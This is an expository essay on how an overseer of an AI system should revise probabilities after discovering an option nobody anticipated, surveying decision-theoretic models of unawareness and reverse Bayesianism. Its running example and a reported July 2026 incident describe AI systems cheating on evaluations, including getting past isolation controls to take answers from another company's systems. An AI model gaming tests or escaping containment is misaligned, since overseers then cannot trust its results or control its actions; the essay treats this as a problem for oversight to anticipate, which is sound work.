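# How an overseer should update beliefs when an AI reveals options nobody anticipated

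## What it means to be unaware of an option

In decision theory and the philosophy of belief, a person is unaware of a possibility when they don't have it in mind at all. Unawareness differs from doubt, because someone who thinks rain unlikely has considered it, while someone unaware of a possibility has no opinion about how likely it is. Awareness growth occurs when a person comes to consider a possibility they had been unaware of. Economists and computer scientists have modeled both unawareness and awareness growth for more than thirty years, but philosophers took up the general problem only recently, according to Steele and Stefánsson in *Beyond Uncertainty*.

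The problem is a practical one for anybody who oversees an AI system. An overseer, meaning a person or body that tests or supervises such a system and judges its risk, works from a list of things the system might do and a probability for each. Now and then the system does something that is not on the list. The overseer then has to revise the list and the probabilities together, and the standard rule for learning from evidence covers only the case where the list stays as it was. (In decision theory an "option" usually belongs to the person deciding. The options at issue here belong to the AI system, so for the overseer each of them is one more way the world might turn out.)

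### Three outcomes and a rule for learning

Suppose an overseer puts an AI system through a hard test many times and sorts the runs into three outcomes: the system solves the test as the test's designers intended, fails, or cheats by a shortcut the overseer already knows about. For the next run, the overseer assigns a probability of 0.60 to an intended solution, 0.36 to a failure and 0.04 to the known shortcut.

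These three outcomes are the overseer's state space, the set of mutually exclusive possibilities to which the overseer assigns probabilities. Exactly one of them should be true of any run, so the probabilities add up to 1. The prior is the set of probabilities the overseer assigns before any discovery.

The standard Bayesian rule for changing a prior is conditionalisation. On learning A, the new probability of B is the old probability of B given A:

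P_A(B) = P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is greater than 0.

Suppose the overseer learns that the next run ended in a correct answer, but not how the system reached it. That rules out failure. The old probability of a correct answer was 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.64, so the probability of the intended solution rises to 0.60 / 0.64 = 0.9375, and that of the known shortcut rises to 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.0625. The intended solution is still fifteen times as likely as the shortcut.

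In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson split the rule into two parts. Certainty assigns probability 1 to what the person has learned. Rigidity leaves all probabilities conditional on what was learned unchanged, which is why the fifteen-to-one ratio stays the same. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to drop Certainty and keep Rigidity. If a damaged record leaves the overseer only 90 per cent sure that the answer was correct, the probabilities are about 0.84 for the intended solution (0.9 × 0.9375), about 0.06 for the shortcut and 0.10 for failure.

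Then comes a run in which the system obtains the correct answer from another computer system, outside the test. Nobody had listed that.

The overseer cannot conditionalise on this event because the prior gives it no probability. The prior covers only the listed outcomes and combinations of them, such as "fails or takes the shortcut", and the event is none of these. Jeffrey conditionalisation does not help, because it also redistributes probability over a fixed set of possibilities. Assigning the event a probability of zero after the fact does not help either, because the formula then gives 0 divided by 0. The overseer could record the run as a known shortcut, but that record would be false.

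Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* distinguishes gaining new evidence from gaining new awareness. The overseer gained both in that run. If a colleague had only asked whether the system might fetch the answer from somewhere else, the overseer would have become aware of the option without gaining any evidence about what the system does. The overseer no longer has to estimate what the system did in that run, only what it will do in the next one.

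| Outcome of the next run | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the test as intended | 0.60 | ? |
| Fails | 0.36 | ? |
| Cheats by the known shortcut | 0.04 | ? |
| Takes the answer from an outside system | no entry | ? |

*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) argues that orthodox Bayesianism cannot account for becoming aware of a new option, because it treats all learning as updating prior beliefs. The paper proposes first revising the set of possibilities and then extending the probabilities to the new set. The best-known rule for the second step, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the relative probabilities of the old outcomes but does not determine how much probability the new ones should get.

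### Why unawareness is not probability zero

An overseer who is unaware of the outside-system event is in a different position from one who has unknowingly given it a probability of zero. *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2009) shows that the difference can show up in what people choose. Many readers of the economic literature apparently equated the two; the economist Burkhard Schipper quotes a referee who called this view "folk wisdom" and was unsure whether it was right.

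Being unaware of an event differs from giving it probability 0. An overseer who gives probability 0 to "a run takes its answer from an outside system" must give probability 1 to "no run takes its answer from an outside system". That overseer is certain of the second statement and should be willing to bet on it. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, speaks of betting one's entire wealth. An overseer who is unaware of the event has no such certainty, because they have never considered either statement. In Schipper's model, a person's beliefs are probabilities over descriptions of the world in some vocabulary. A vocabulary that cannot express an event cannot express its negation either, so both probabilities are undefined.

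Schipper's test for telling the two apart uses a buyer who is about to acquire a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Three contracts differ only in their small print about the lawsuit. The numbers are what the buyer ends up with.

| Contract | If there is a lawsuit | If there is no lawsuit | As it looks to a buyer who never thinks of lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the buyer bears the cost | 80 | 100 | 100 |
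| 2: the seller bears the cost | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3: the seller bears the cost, and the buyer pays extra if no lawsuit comes | 100 | 80 | 100 |

A buyer who gives the lawsuit probability zero is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but prefers contract 2 to contract 3, since the extra clause in contract 3 is a sure loss of 20. A buyer certain that the lawsuit is coming is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 and prefers both to contract 1. No probability for the lawsuit can explain a buyer who is indifferent among all three, because that buyer would have to give zero both to the lawsuit and to its absence, and the two probabilities must add up to 1. Schipper proves more generally that a person who otherwise maximises expected utility is unaware of an event exactly when neither the event nor its negation makes a difference to their choices.

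Schipper concedes that the test has a weakness as a practical measurement. A buyer who reads the small print may start thinking about lawsuits, so the experiment can remove the unawareness it was meant to detect. An observer may still catch a single inconsistency, in which the buyer prefers one contract to a second and the second to a third, but after learning something from the wording of the third, prefers the third to the first.

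An overseer's written test plan is probably the best evidence of whether its author was unaware of an option or had ruled it out. If the plan says "the environment has no route to outside systems, so answers cannot come from there", its author gave that route a probability at or near zero and relied on that. If the plan doesn't mention outside systems, the author was more likely unaware of the option, although they may have thought the point too obvious to write down. Conditionalisation fails whether an option was given a probability of exactly zero or never considered. But if the author ruled the option out, they usually had reasons, and after the discovery someone can go back and find out which of them was bad, which isn't possible if the author never considered the option.

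A person can be unaware of even an ordinary possibility. Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if they could bring it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this definition, unawareness includes both early industrialists' lack of any concept of a global greenhouse effect and plain absent-mindedness. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a conservationist considers releasing a moth to eat an invasive cactus. She knows what moths and pests are, but it does not occur to her that the moth might become a pest. The overseer is in much the same position. They knew about computers that hold answers and networks that lead to them, but had not connected them with this test.

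### Expansion and refinement

Awareness can grow by expansion, which adds new possibilities alongside the old ones, or by refinement, which splits old possibilities into more detailed ones. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with an evening at the cinema. You don't know which film is showing, but you think it will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, which makes four possibilities. If it then occurs to you that the film could be a drama, your awareness expands to include a French drama and a German drama, each of which excludes all of the old four. If it occurs to you instead that your French and German are poor, and that the dialogue might be hard or easy to follow, your awareness is refined, because each of the four possibilities splits into two. Expansion and refinement can happen at once, and a refinement may split only some of the old possibilities, as it would if French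 films varied in difficulty and German ones did not.

The overseer's list contains intended solutions, failures and uses of the known shortcut. The discovery is an expansion because a run that takes its answer from an outside system is none of these. Splitting failed runs into those that run out of time and those that end in a wrong answer would be a refinement of the same list.

The overseer can split failure by dividing its old probability of 0.36, say into 0.20 and 0.16, and leaving the other two outcomes at 0.60 and 0.04. In an expansion, however, the fourth outcome's probability has to come from the other three, because theirs already add up to 1. If the outside system gets 0.05, the other three must share the remaining 0.95.

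Whether a discovery counts as an expansion or a refinement depends partly on wording. If the overseer's third outcome had been "cheats", without the words "by a known shortcut", it would arguably have included the new event as a kind of cheating nobody had pictured. The discovery would then count as a refinement, and the overseer could have conditionalised on "cheats", to which it had assigned 0.04. That update would be formally tidy but doubtful, because the overseer arrived at 0.04 by considering only known shortcuts.

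The philosopher Chloé de Canson goes further and denies that discovering an option ever expands the set of possibilities. De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesian beliefs always include "something else" alongside the possibilities a person has actively in mind. In de Canson's example, a person expects a wrapped book to be a novel or a collection of poems, then thinks of short stories. On this view, the person has split "something else" into "stories" and "something else still". Every discovery is then a refinement of this kind, and the orthodox framework can stay as it is.

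This would help an overseer who had reserved a probability of, say, 0.02 for possibilities not yet thought of. It does little for the overseer in the example, whose three outcomes have probabilities that add up to 1. "Something else" then has probability zero, and the division fails as before. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people generally keep such a reserve or could say what it covers. They prefer a model that allows for people who are unaware of their own unawareness. Test plans that assign their listed outcomes probabilities adding up to exactly 1 are some reason to think that overseers can be among these people.

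### Three kinds of surprise

An overseer can be surprised without any growth in awareness. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish whether a person expected to learn something from whether its content was familiar. Their conservationist may hear about a drought when she expected no news, but she had already considered drought as a possibility, so she can conditionalise on it in the ordinary way. How surprised an overseer feels is therefore a poor guide to which revision is needed.

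An overseer may find that an ability already on the list is stronger than expected. Suppose the overseer's 0.60 for an intended solution was an average of two hypotheses: probability 0.75 that the system solves half of such tests, and 0.25 that it solves nine in ten. Five intended solutions in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis from 0.25 to about 0.86, and the forecast for the next run from 0.60 to about 0.85. The overseer can make this large change by conditionalisation alone, without altering the list of outcomes.

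A failed safeguard differs from an option nobody thought of. Suppose a more careful overseer had thought of outside help and relied on a barrier to prevent it. This overseer expected the system to try in one run out of ten, and the barrier to let one attempt in a hundred through, so the probability of the system getting outside help in any given run was 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The rule works here because the overseer had assigned the event a probability, even though it was small. The one-in-a-hundred estimate most needs revising, along with every other estimate that assumed the barrier would hold. The overseer may have been about right on how often the system tries.

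When nobody has listed an option, the overseer has no earlier probability for it to correct. The overseer has to add an outcome, assign it a probability, and check whether the old probabilities still mean the same thing. For example, the 0.9375 probability of an intended solution given a correct answer assumed that there were only two ways to get a correct answer.

In risk analysis, *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk* (Aven, 2015) similarly divides extreme surprises into three groups: those nobody knew about, those the analyst did not know about but others did, and those the analyst had considered but dismissed as too improbable. The second group matters here because unawareness is always relative to a particular person or body. For example, an engineer may have known for months that the test machines could reach other systems, in which case the overseer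 could have learned this by asking.

One event can also involve both a failed safeguard and an option nobody had considered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under evaluation got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and reached another company's systems. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the models did this to cheat on the evaluation. The controls show that somebody had thought about models reaching the internet, but not that anybody had thought about models using another company's systems to cheat. An overseer who treats the event only as a failed safeguard will repair the barrier and may well go back to a list of three outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1.

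## How formal models represent possibilities an agent lacks

An overseer who has never thought of the outside system has no probability for it, but anyone who models that overseer knows about the system and has to represent it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that, under a few conditions that are hard to give up, the modeller can't do this by listing all four outcomes and treating the overseer as poorly informed about them.

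### Why a single state space fails

A standard state-space model has one set of states, S, and an event is any set of those states. For each event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows E, U(E) is the set of states in which the person is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". The theorem assumes three conditions on unawareness and one on knowledge.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
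|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Someone unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they don't know it | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) |
| KU introspection | Nobody knows that they are unaware of one specific event | K(U(E)) = ∅ |
| AU introspection | Someone unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) |
| Necessitation | Everybody knows whatever is true in every state | K(S) = S |

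If all four hold, U(E) is empty for every event, so nobody is ever unaware of anything. The proof takes one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

Let E be the event that a run takes its answer from an outside system, and suppose the overseer is unaware of E in some state. By AU introspection, the overseer is also unaware of their own unawareness, U(E). By Plausibility, they then don't know that they don't know U(E). But by KU introspection, the overseer doesn't know U(E) in any state, and by Necessitation, they know whatever is true in every state, so they do know that they don't know U(E). This is a contradiction, so there is no state in which the overseer is unaware of E.

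Weakening Necessitation helps little. Dekel and colleagues replace it with the condition that anyone aware of a statement knows the obvious truths about it, such as "if E, then E". Under this condition, a person who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

Before the theorem, some economists had hoped to model unawareness by dropping the assumption that people who don't know something know that they don't know it. Dekel and colleagues test this on a Sherlock Holmes story in which the dog barks if a man breaks in and the cat howls if a dog breaks in. One night neither animal makes a sound. Holmes infers that nobody came, but Watson doesn't draw this inference and still considers all three possibilities: a man, a dog or no intruder. Watson doesn't know that a man broke in and doesn't know that he doesn't know it, which looks like unawareness. In the model, however,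 Watson is aware that he is unaware of a human intruder, so he can name the possibility he is supposed to be unaware of.

Standard models have trouble representing possibilities an overseer has never thought of because they make two unstated assumptions. The first is that every state is a full description of the world, in which each statement is either true or false. The second is that a person's knowledge and awareness of a statement depend only on the set of states in which it is true. Together, these assumptions mean that the same states must serve as both the modeler's and the overseer's descriptions of the world, although the overseer's should leave out whatever the overseer has never thought of.

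Not everyone accepts the conclusion. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason standard state spaces could not model two of them. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) disputes the second half of Plausibility, which says that an unaware agent doesn't know that she doesn't know. Dekel and colleagues defend Plausibility only when unawareness means failing to foresee a possibility. A doctor fifty years earlier did not foresee AIDS, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know. Failure to foresee is the sense that matters for an overseer, because nobody asks about an unanticipated option before the AI reveals it.

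### Awareness as a list of sentences

Ten years before the theorem, the computer scientists Fagin and Halpern published a model to which it does not apply. As *Awareness* (Schipper, 2014) explains, each state in the model comes with a list of the sentences that the person is aware of. The person implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in every state they consider possible, and explicitly knows it if it is also on their list.

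The sentences "the run fails or it does not" and "the run uses an outside system or it does not" are both true in every state, so in a standard model they are the same event, and an overseer who knows one knows the other. In Fagin and Halpern's model, the overseer knows the first explicitly but the second only implicitly, because the second isn't on the list of sentences the overseer is aware of. The model therefore drops the assumption that whether an overseer knows a sentence depends only on the set of states in which it is true.

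A written test plan is close to being such a list, so this model is easy to apply to real overseers. However, most work on awareness assumes that a person who is aware of some basic statements is also aware of every combination of them. Schipper doubts that this assumption is harmless, since people often fail to connect their thoughts. If the basic statements are the overseer's separate bits of knowledge about computers and networks, the assumption implies that the overseer is already aware of the outside-system option. To represent an overseer who missed this option, a modeler has to drop the assumption or treat the option as a basic statement of its own.

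Schipper also objects to the notion of implicit knowledge, which he compares to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. Some researchers interpret implicit knowledge as what a person would know if they became aware of the subject. Schipper replies that becoming aware may change the person's state of mind, and therefore what they know. So a modeler can't infer the overseer's new beliefs from the old model.

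### Richer and poorer state spaces

The other solution is to let states be incomplete. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single state space with an ordered family of spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. A projection maps each state in a richer space to the state in a poorer space that remains after deleting whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

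With three basic facts there are eight spaces, one for each selection of facts, and 27 states in all. Each fact is true in nine states, false in nine, and neither true nor false in the nine whose vocabulary lacks it. A person is unaware of a fact when every state they consider possible belongs to a space whose vocabulary lacks that fact.

For the overseer, the poorer space holds the three original outcomes. The richer space below splits failure in two and adds the outside system.

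| State in the richer space | Projects to, in the poorer space |
|---|---|
| Solves the test as intended | Solves the test as intended |
| Fails by running out of time | Fails |
| Fails with a wrong answer | Fails |
| Cheats by the known shortcut | Cheats by the known shortcut |
| Takes the answer from an outside system | ? |

The same three economists later added probabilities to the model in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade* (2013). When a discovery only splits old states, it is natural to require that each poorer state's probability equal the total probability of the richer states that project to it, as with the two kinds of failure.

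The last row is harder, because every richer state has to project to a state in the poorer space, and none of the three outcomes describes this run correctly. Schipper handles such cases with a catch-all state in the poorer space. For example, when someone has seen only red and blue balls drawn from an urn, a green ball projects to "new colour". The overseer's catch-all would be de Canson's "something else", which has probability zero here.

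Alternatively, the modeler can describe each run by facts, as Heifetz and colleagues do in their examples. Suppose the overseer's records cover only whether the answer was correct and whether the system used the known shortcut. Deleting the outside system from the description of the new run leaves "correct answer, no known shortcut", which the overseer had been counting as an intended solution. The new outcome then takes its probability only from the 0.60 assigned to the intended solution. If it gets 0.05, the intended solution drops to 0.55 and the other two outcomes keep their probabilities. An overseer should therefore check what the old labels recorded before deciding where the new probability comes from.

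The ordered family satisfies all four conditions of the 1998 theorem and still allows unawareness. The statement "the overseer does not know that they are unaware of E" now holds only in states whose vocabulary includes E. The overseer considers none of those states possible and so doesn't know the statement, which avoids the contradiction.

Another advantage is that a single model can represent several people who are unaware of different things. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm has thought of a lawsuit but not of an innovation that would raise the firm's value, while a buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. Each can know what the other has not thought of. The same kind of model can represent an engineer who knows that the test machines can reach other systems and that the overseer has never considered this. According to Schipper, Halpern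 and Rêgo have shown that a common version of Fagin and Halpern's model can express exactly the same things, so the choice between the two is largely a matter of convenience.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) uses a single state space but limits which events a person can perceive. For example, a patient thinks he has disease A, B or C, and then hears that C comes in two variants. Both variants were in the state space all along, but the patient could perceive only their union. This approach is simpler than using a family of spaces. It suits refinement well but the overseer's discovery less well, because the model would have to treat the outside-system run as part of one of the three old outcomes from the start.

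### States built from acts and consequences

The models so far take the list of states as given. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, construct it from the acts available to a person and their possible consequences. Each state assigns one consequence to every act. If the overseer can run the next test as before or with a person watching, and the result can be valid or invalid either way, there are four states.

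| Overseer's act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test as before | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Run it with a person watching | valid | valid | invalid | invalid |

In general, n consequences and m acts give n^m states. If the overseer thinks of a third act, such as running the test on a sealed-off machine, this refines the state space into 2³ = 8 states. Each old state splits in two, depending on whether the sealed-off machine would give a valid result. If the overseer instead discovers a third consequence, such as disruption to another company, this expands the state space to 3² = 9 states: the original four and five more in which at least one act causes disruption.

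Karni and Vierø also separate the states a person can conceive of from those they consider feasible. An overseer who is sure that a watched test always gives a valid result would list states 3 and 4 but give them probability zero. If a watched test then gives an invalid result, the table keeps its four columns, and the overseer has to give some probability to columns that had none. The construction distinguishes a possibility that somebody wrongly ruled out from one that nobody had thought of. Karni and Vierø built their updating rule, reverse Bayesianism, on this construction.

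An AI system's new option does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is an event in the overseer's state space, not one of the overseer's acts, so it adds no row to the table. If using an outside system does nothing worse than invalidate the result, it adds no column either, because invalid results were already on the list of consequences. The state space then stays the same, even though the overseer has become aware of something important.

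The table does change if the discovery includes a new consequence. The OpenAI incident of July 2026, for example, affected a company that had no part in the test. For an overseer who had not considered such a consequence, the number of states rises from four to nine. If the incident also prompts them to add the sealed-off machine as a third act, three acts and three consequences give 27 states, and only eight leave out the new consequence.

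This construction helps an overseer choose among safeguards because it shows what each one might lead to. It is a poor substitute for the list of outcomes, though, because it doesn't record how the AI system behaved. Two columns can look the same to the overseer even if the system cheated in one and the test software crashed in the other. The overseer needs both lists to estimate how likely the system is to take the outside route again.

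### Searching for actions nobody has found

So far the overseer has discovered options without looking for them, but people can also search for what they are missing. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) models such a search. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of repeated choice, in which each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities and earns a reward. The paper adds an "explore" action, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action that the decision maker did not know about.

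How well this works depends on the discovery probability D(j, t), the chance that the t-th attempt reveals something when j actions remain hidden and all earlier attempts have failed. This chance rises for someone feeling for the power button on a new phone, because each failure leaves fewer places to try. It may fall for someone looking for a mathematical proof, because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists. It stays constant in a random search.

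In one example, a decision maker knows that exactly one better action exists and how much it would earn. Attempt t to find it succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)². The chance of having found nothing after t attempts is then (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which stays above one half however long the search lasts. The first row below shows this case, and the other two apply the same calculation to searches in which the chance of success per attempt falls more slowly or not at all.

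| Chance of success on attempt t | Nothing found after 10 attempts | Nothing found after 100 attempts | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 every time | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0 |

In general, whether an agent can learn to behave near-optimally depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. If the sum grows without limit, a method that Halpern and colleagues call URMAX learns to behave near-optimally, without knowing in advance how many actions there are. The learning time depends on how fast the sum grows. It is manageable (polynomial) if the sum of the first t terms grows like the logarithm of t, but can be exponential if the sum grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm.

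URMAX also has a rule for when to stop looking for new actions. With a constant discovery chance of 0.05, a single state and an overall error allowance of 5 per cent, it stops after 88 failed attempts. By then the chance of having missed a remaining action is about 1 per cent. A testing team could use the same arithmetic to decide how long to look for unknown ways to cheat.

URMAX needs D as an input, and an overseer rarely has a reliable curve for it. The overseer's search may also differ from the AI system's. A system that tries things in every run could be in the third row of the table while the people testing it are in the first. In that case, the system will almost certainly find the option eventually, but the testers may never find it. Only someone who suspects that there is something to find would explore at all.

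### Suspecting that something is missing

*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) models how beliefs change when a person suspects that they are unaware of something and turns out to be right. It represents the suspicion with "shadow propositions", placeholders for statements that the person believes may exist but cannot formulate. When the person becomes aware of a new statement, it replaces a shadow proposition. The person drops every state that had too few shadow propositions to accommodate the discovery and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If the person has also learned that the new statement is true, they then conditionalise on it.

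Suppose the overseer gives probability 0.8 to having thought of everything relevant about the test machines, and 0.2 to missing one thing. They give the machines' documentation a 0.95 probability of being accurate in the first case and 0.5 in the second, for an overall probability of 0.86 (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5). Then a colleague asks about outside systems. The overseer now knows they had missed something, which rules out the first case. The probability that the documentation is accurate therefore falls from 0.86 to 0.5, although nobody has yet offered any evidence about the documentation or the machines.

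Becoming aware can also add uncertainty. An overseer may have had two vague suspicions, that there was some unknown way to cheat and that the test had some hidden fault. When the overseer learns of the outside system, it may be unclear which suspicion the system matches. Halpern and Piermont let the person divide the probability between the two readings in any proportion, because nothing in the old model determines which is right.

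Their rule does not constrain someone who gave zero probability to having missed something. The overseer whose probabilities for the three outcomes add up to 1 may be in that position, and if so, the model allows them to adopt any new probabilities.

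## Keeping the odds among the old possibilities

Reverse Bayesianism is the rule that awareness growth leaves the probability ratios among old possibilities unchanged. Let A and B be two old possibilities that exclude each other and had positive probability, and let P⁺ stand for the probabilities after the discovery. Then:

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

The overseer originally assigned probabilities of 0.60 to an intended solution, 0.36 to a failure and 0.04 to the known shortcut, a ratio of 15:9:1. If the outside system gets 0.05, the old outcomes share the remaining 0.95, and the only way to keep their ratio is to assign them 0.57, 0.342 and 0.038. In general, if the new outcome gets probability δ, the overseer multiplies every old probability by 1 − δ.

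The name comes from running conditionalisation backwards. If the overseer adopts the new probabilities and then learns that the next run will not use an outside system, conditionalising gives 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60 for an intended solution, 0.36 for a failure and 0.04 for the shortcut. These are the overseer's original probabilities.

In a refinement the rule is stricter. The old outcomes still cover everything, so keeping the ratios means keeping the probabilities themselves.

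### Two derivations

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive the rule from choices between bets. They assume that a person maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery. They link the person's preferences before and after with an axiom called awareness consistency. Under this axiom, if two bets pay the same in every newly discovered state, the discovery doesn't change which of them the person prefers.

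Two bets on the overseer's list show how this works. The first pays a prize if the next run fails. The second pays a lottery ticket with a 60 per cent chance of the same prize if the next run ends in an intended solution. Before the discovery, each bet gives the overseer a 0.36 chance of the prize (0.60 × 0.6 for the second), so the overseer is indifferent between them. The overseer then learns about the outside system, and both bets pay nothing if the run uses it. By awareness consistency, the overseer is still indifferent. That is possible only if P⁺(failure) = 0.6 × P⁺(intended solution), which keeps the old ratio of 0.36 to 0.60.

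The rule of keeping the old odds depends almost entirely on the awareness consistency axiom, which Karni and Vierø compare to Leonard Savage's "sure-thing principle", that a choice between two acts should not depend on cases in which they have the same result. The comparison makes the axiom look safer than it is. Savage's principle concerns one person with one set of beliefs, whereas awareness consistency requires that the person learn nothing from a discovery about how likely the old outcomes are relative to one another. An overseer who reads the discovery as a sign that the system is generally inclined to cheat would now prefer a bet on the known shortcut to one that used to be equally good, and would violate the axiom without making any obvious mistake.

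The result does not, however, require people to maximise expected utility. Because many experiments have found that people systematically depart from it, Karni and Vierø later derived the same ratios from a weaker assumption, which is only that people have definite probabilities and that a discovery doesn't change whether they would rather bet on an old state or on a lottery with known odds.

Philosophers have mostly started from conditional probabilities instead. Richard Bradley's version, from 2017, is called Rigid Extension, and Pettigrew describes it as closely related to reverse Bayesianism. If V is the statement that one of the old possibilities is true, the principle for an expansion is:

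P⁺(A | V) = P(A)

The overseer's old probabilities become conditional on the next run ending in one of the three old ways. This extends Rigidity, the part of conditionalisation that leaves conditional probabilities unchanged, to a larger set of possibilities. The rationale is that merely noticing a fourth outcome gives no reason to favour one of the original three over the others.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn defended a similar view of scientific theories in 2016, but they included a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", and a new theory gets its probability from that. In Schipper's urn example, someone who gives red a probability of one half, blue one quarter and "a new colour" one quarter can respond to a green ball by dividing the last quarter between green and colours still unseen. The probabilities of red and blue don't change, so their ratio is trivially preserved.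 The overseer has no catch-all and so has to scale down the probabilities of the old outcomes.

Both derivations cover only awareness growth. The overseer should account for evidence from the run in a separate step of ordinary learning, which may change the ratios.

The rule does extend to an overseer who had thought of the outside system and ruled it out. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away and so bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors knew about bowls of water and about yellow fever, but did not think one could lead to the other. When an event that had been assigned probability zero turns out to be possible, Karni and Vierø's theorem has the same form as before: the event gets some positive probability, and all the other probabilities shrink in proportion.

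### The missing number

The bets in the derivation paid the same if a run used the outside system, so the overseer's preference between them could not depend on how likely that was. This is also why the rule does not determine δ. The table shows three sets of probabilities that all satisfy the rule. The last row assumes that runs using the outside system end in a correct answer.

| | Outside system gets 0.01 | Outside system gets 0.05 | Outside system gets 0.50 |
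|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the test as intended | 0.594 | 0.570 | 0.300 |
| Fails | 0.356 | 0.342 | 0.180 |
| Cheats by the known shortcut | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Takes the answer from an outside system | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| Cheats in either way | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.520 |
| Solved as intended, given a correct answer | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.37 |

An overseer in the first column and one in the last column are both reverse Bayesians. The first would hardly change anything, while the second expects more than half of all runs to involve cheating and has little reason to trust a correct answer.

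Karni and Vierø admit that their theory does not predict the probability of the new events, but deny that this is a serious limitation. They argue that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't supply a prior either. It only connects the prior to the posterior, and in Savage's theory the prior comes from a person's preferences. Someone could find the overseer's δ the same way, by asking what lottery the overseer would accept in exchange for a bet on the outside system.

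The parallel is fair in theory, but it is less reassuring to an overseer who has to decide this week whether to continue testing. Asking overseers what they would bet measures how worried they are. To find out how worried they should be, they need data or some further principle.

### Act independence

On the four-outcome list, δ determines all the other probabilities. A table of acts and consequences needs more than δ, because one discovery can add several states at once. In the example of the overseer choosing between an unwatched and a watched run, discovering that a run can disrupt another company increased the number of states from four to nine, and the ratio rule covers only the original four. Suppose that before the discovery, the overseer gave the result a 0.96 probability of being valid if the run was unwatched and 0.99 if it was watched.

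Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, close the gap by assuming that what one act would lead to is statistically independent of what any other would lead to. The overseer then needs only the probability of disruption under each act, say 0.05 unwatched and 0.01 watched, and can calculate the other probabilities by multiplication.

| | Watched run: valid | Watched run: invalid | Watched run: disruption |
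|---|---|---|---|
| Unwatched run: valid | 0.8939 | 0.0090 | 0.0091 |
| Unwatched run: invalid | 0.0372 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Unwatched run: disruption | 0.0490 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

The four old states now have a total probability of 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, divided in the same proportions as before. The rest goes to the five states in which at least one kind of run causes disruption.

The assumption is reasonable for some acts but not others. Chakravarty and colleagues think it probably holds for two unrelated energy projects, because whether drilling for gas contaminates groundwater has little to do with whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. It fails for sharing needles and having unprotected sex, because the risk of catching HIV from either depends on how common the virus is.

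The overseer's acts look more like the HIV case. Watched and unwatched runs use the same AI system and probably the same machines, so whatever makes disruption likely in one makes it likelier in the other. This matters if the overseer wants to use watching as a safeguard. The table treats the two outcomes as independent, so learning that an unwatched run would cause disruption leaves the probability that a watched run would do so at 0.01. With a correlation of 0.3, that probability would rise to about 0.14. Chakravarty and colleagues also work out what a person has to know when independence fails. If several acts can have the new consequence, this includes the joint probability that it follows from them, which an overseer will seldom know.

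The assumption doesn't help with δ, because the theorems assume that the probabilities of the new events are learned from the discovery. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), an earlier version of the work by the same three economists, applies the assumption to a regulator, such as an environmental or health agency, that has to revise safety standards after learning of a new risk. The regulator's position is close to the overseer's, and a regulator that doesn't know how probable the new harm is can't derive a standard from the theorems.

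### Discoveries that rule something out

A discovery can also show that something on the old list cannot happen. The original theory covered this only when the discovery adds no new consequence, and the person then conditionalises in the ordinary way. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, extend it to discoveries that both add a consequence and rule out an old state. In their example, an injured athlete is sure he will miss next month's competition without a painkiller and gives himself an even chance of making it with one. He then discovers that the drug is so addictive that taking it means rehabilitation, and perhaps never competing again. This discovery adds a new consequence, the end of his career, and rules out the state in which the drug gets him ready by next month.

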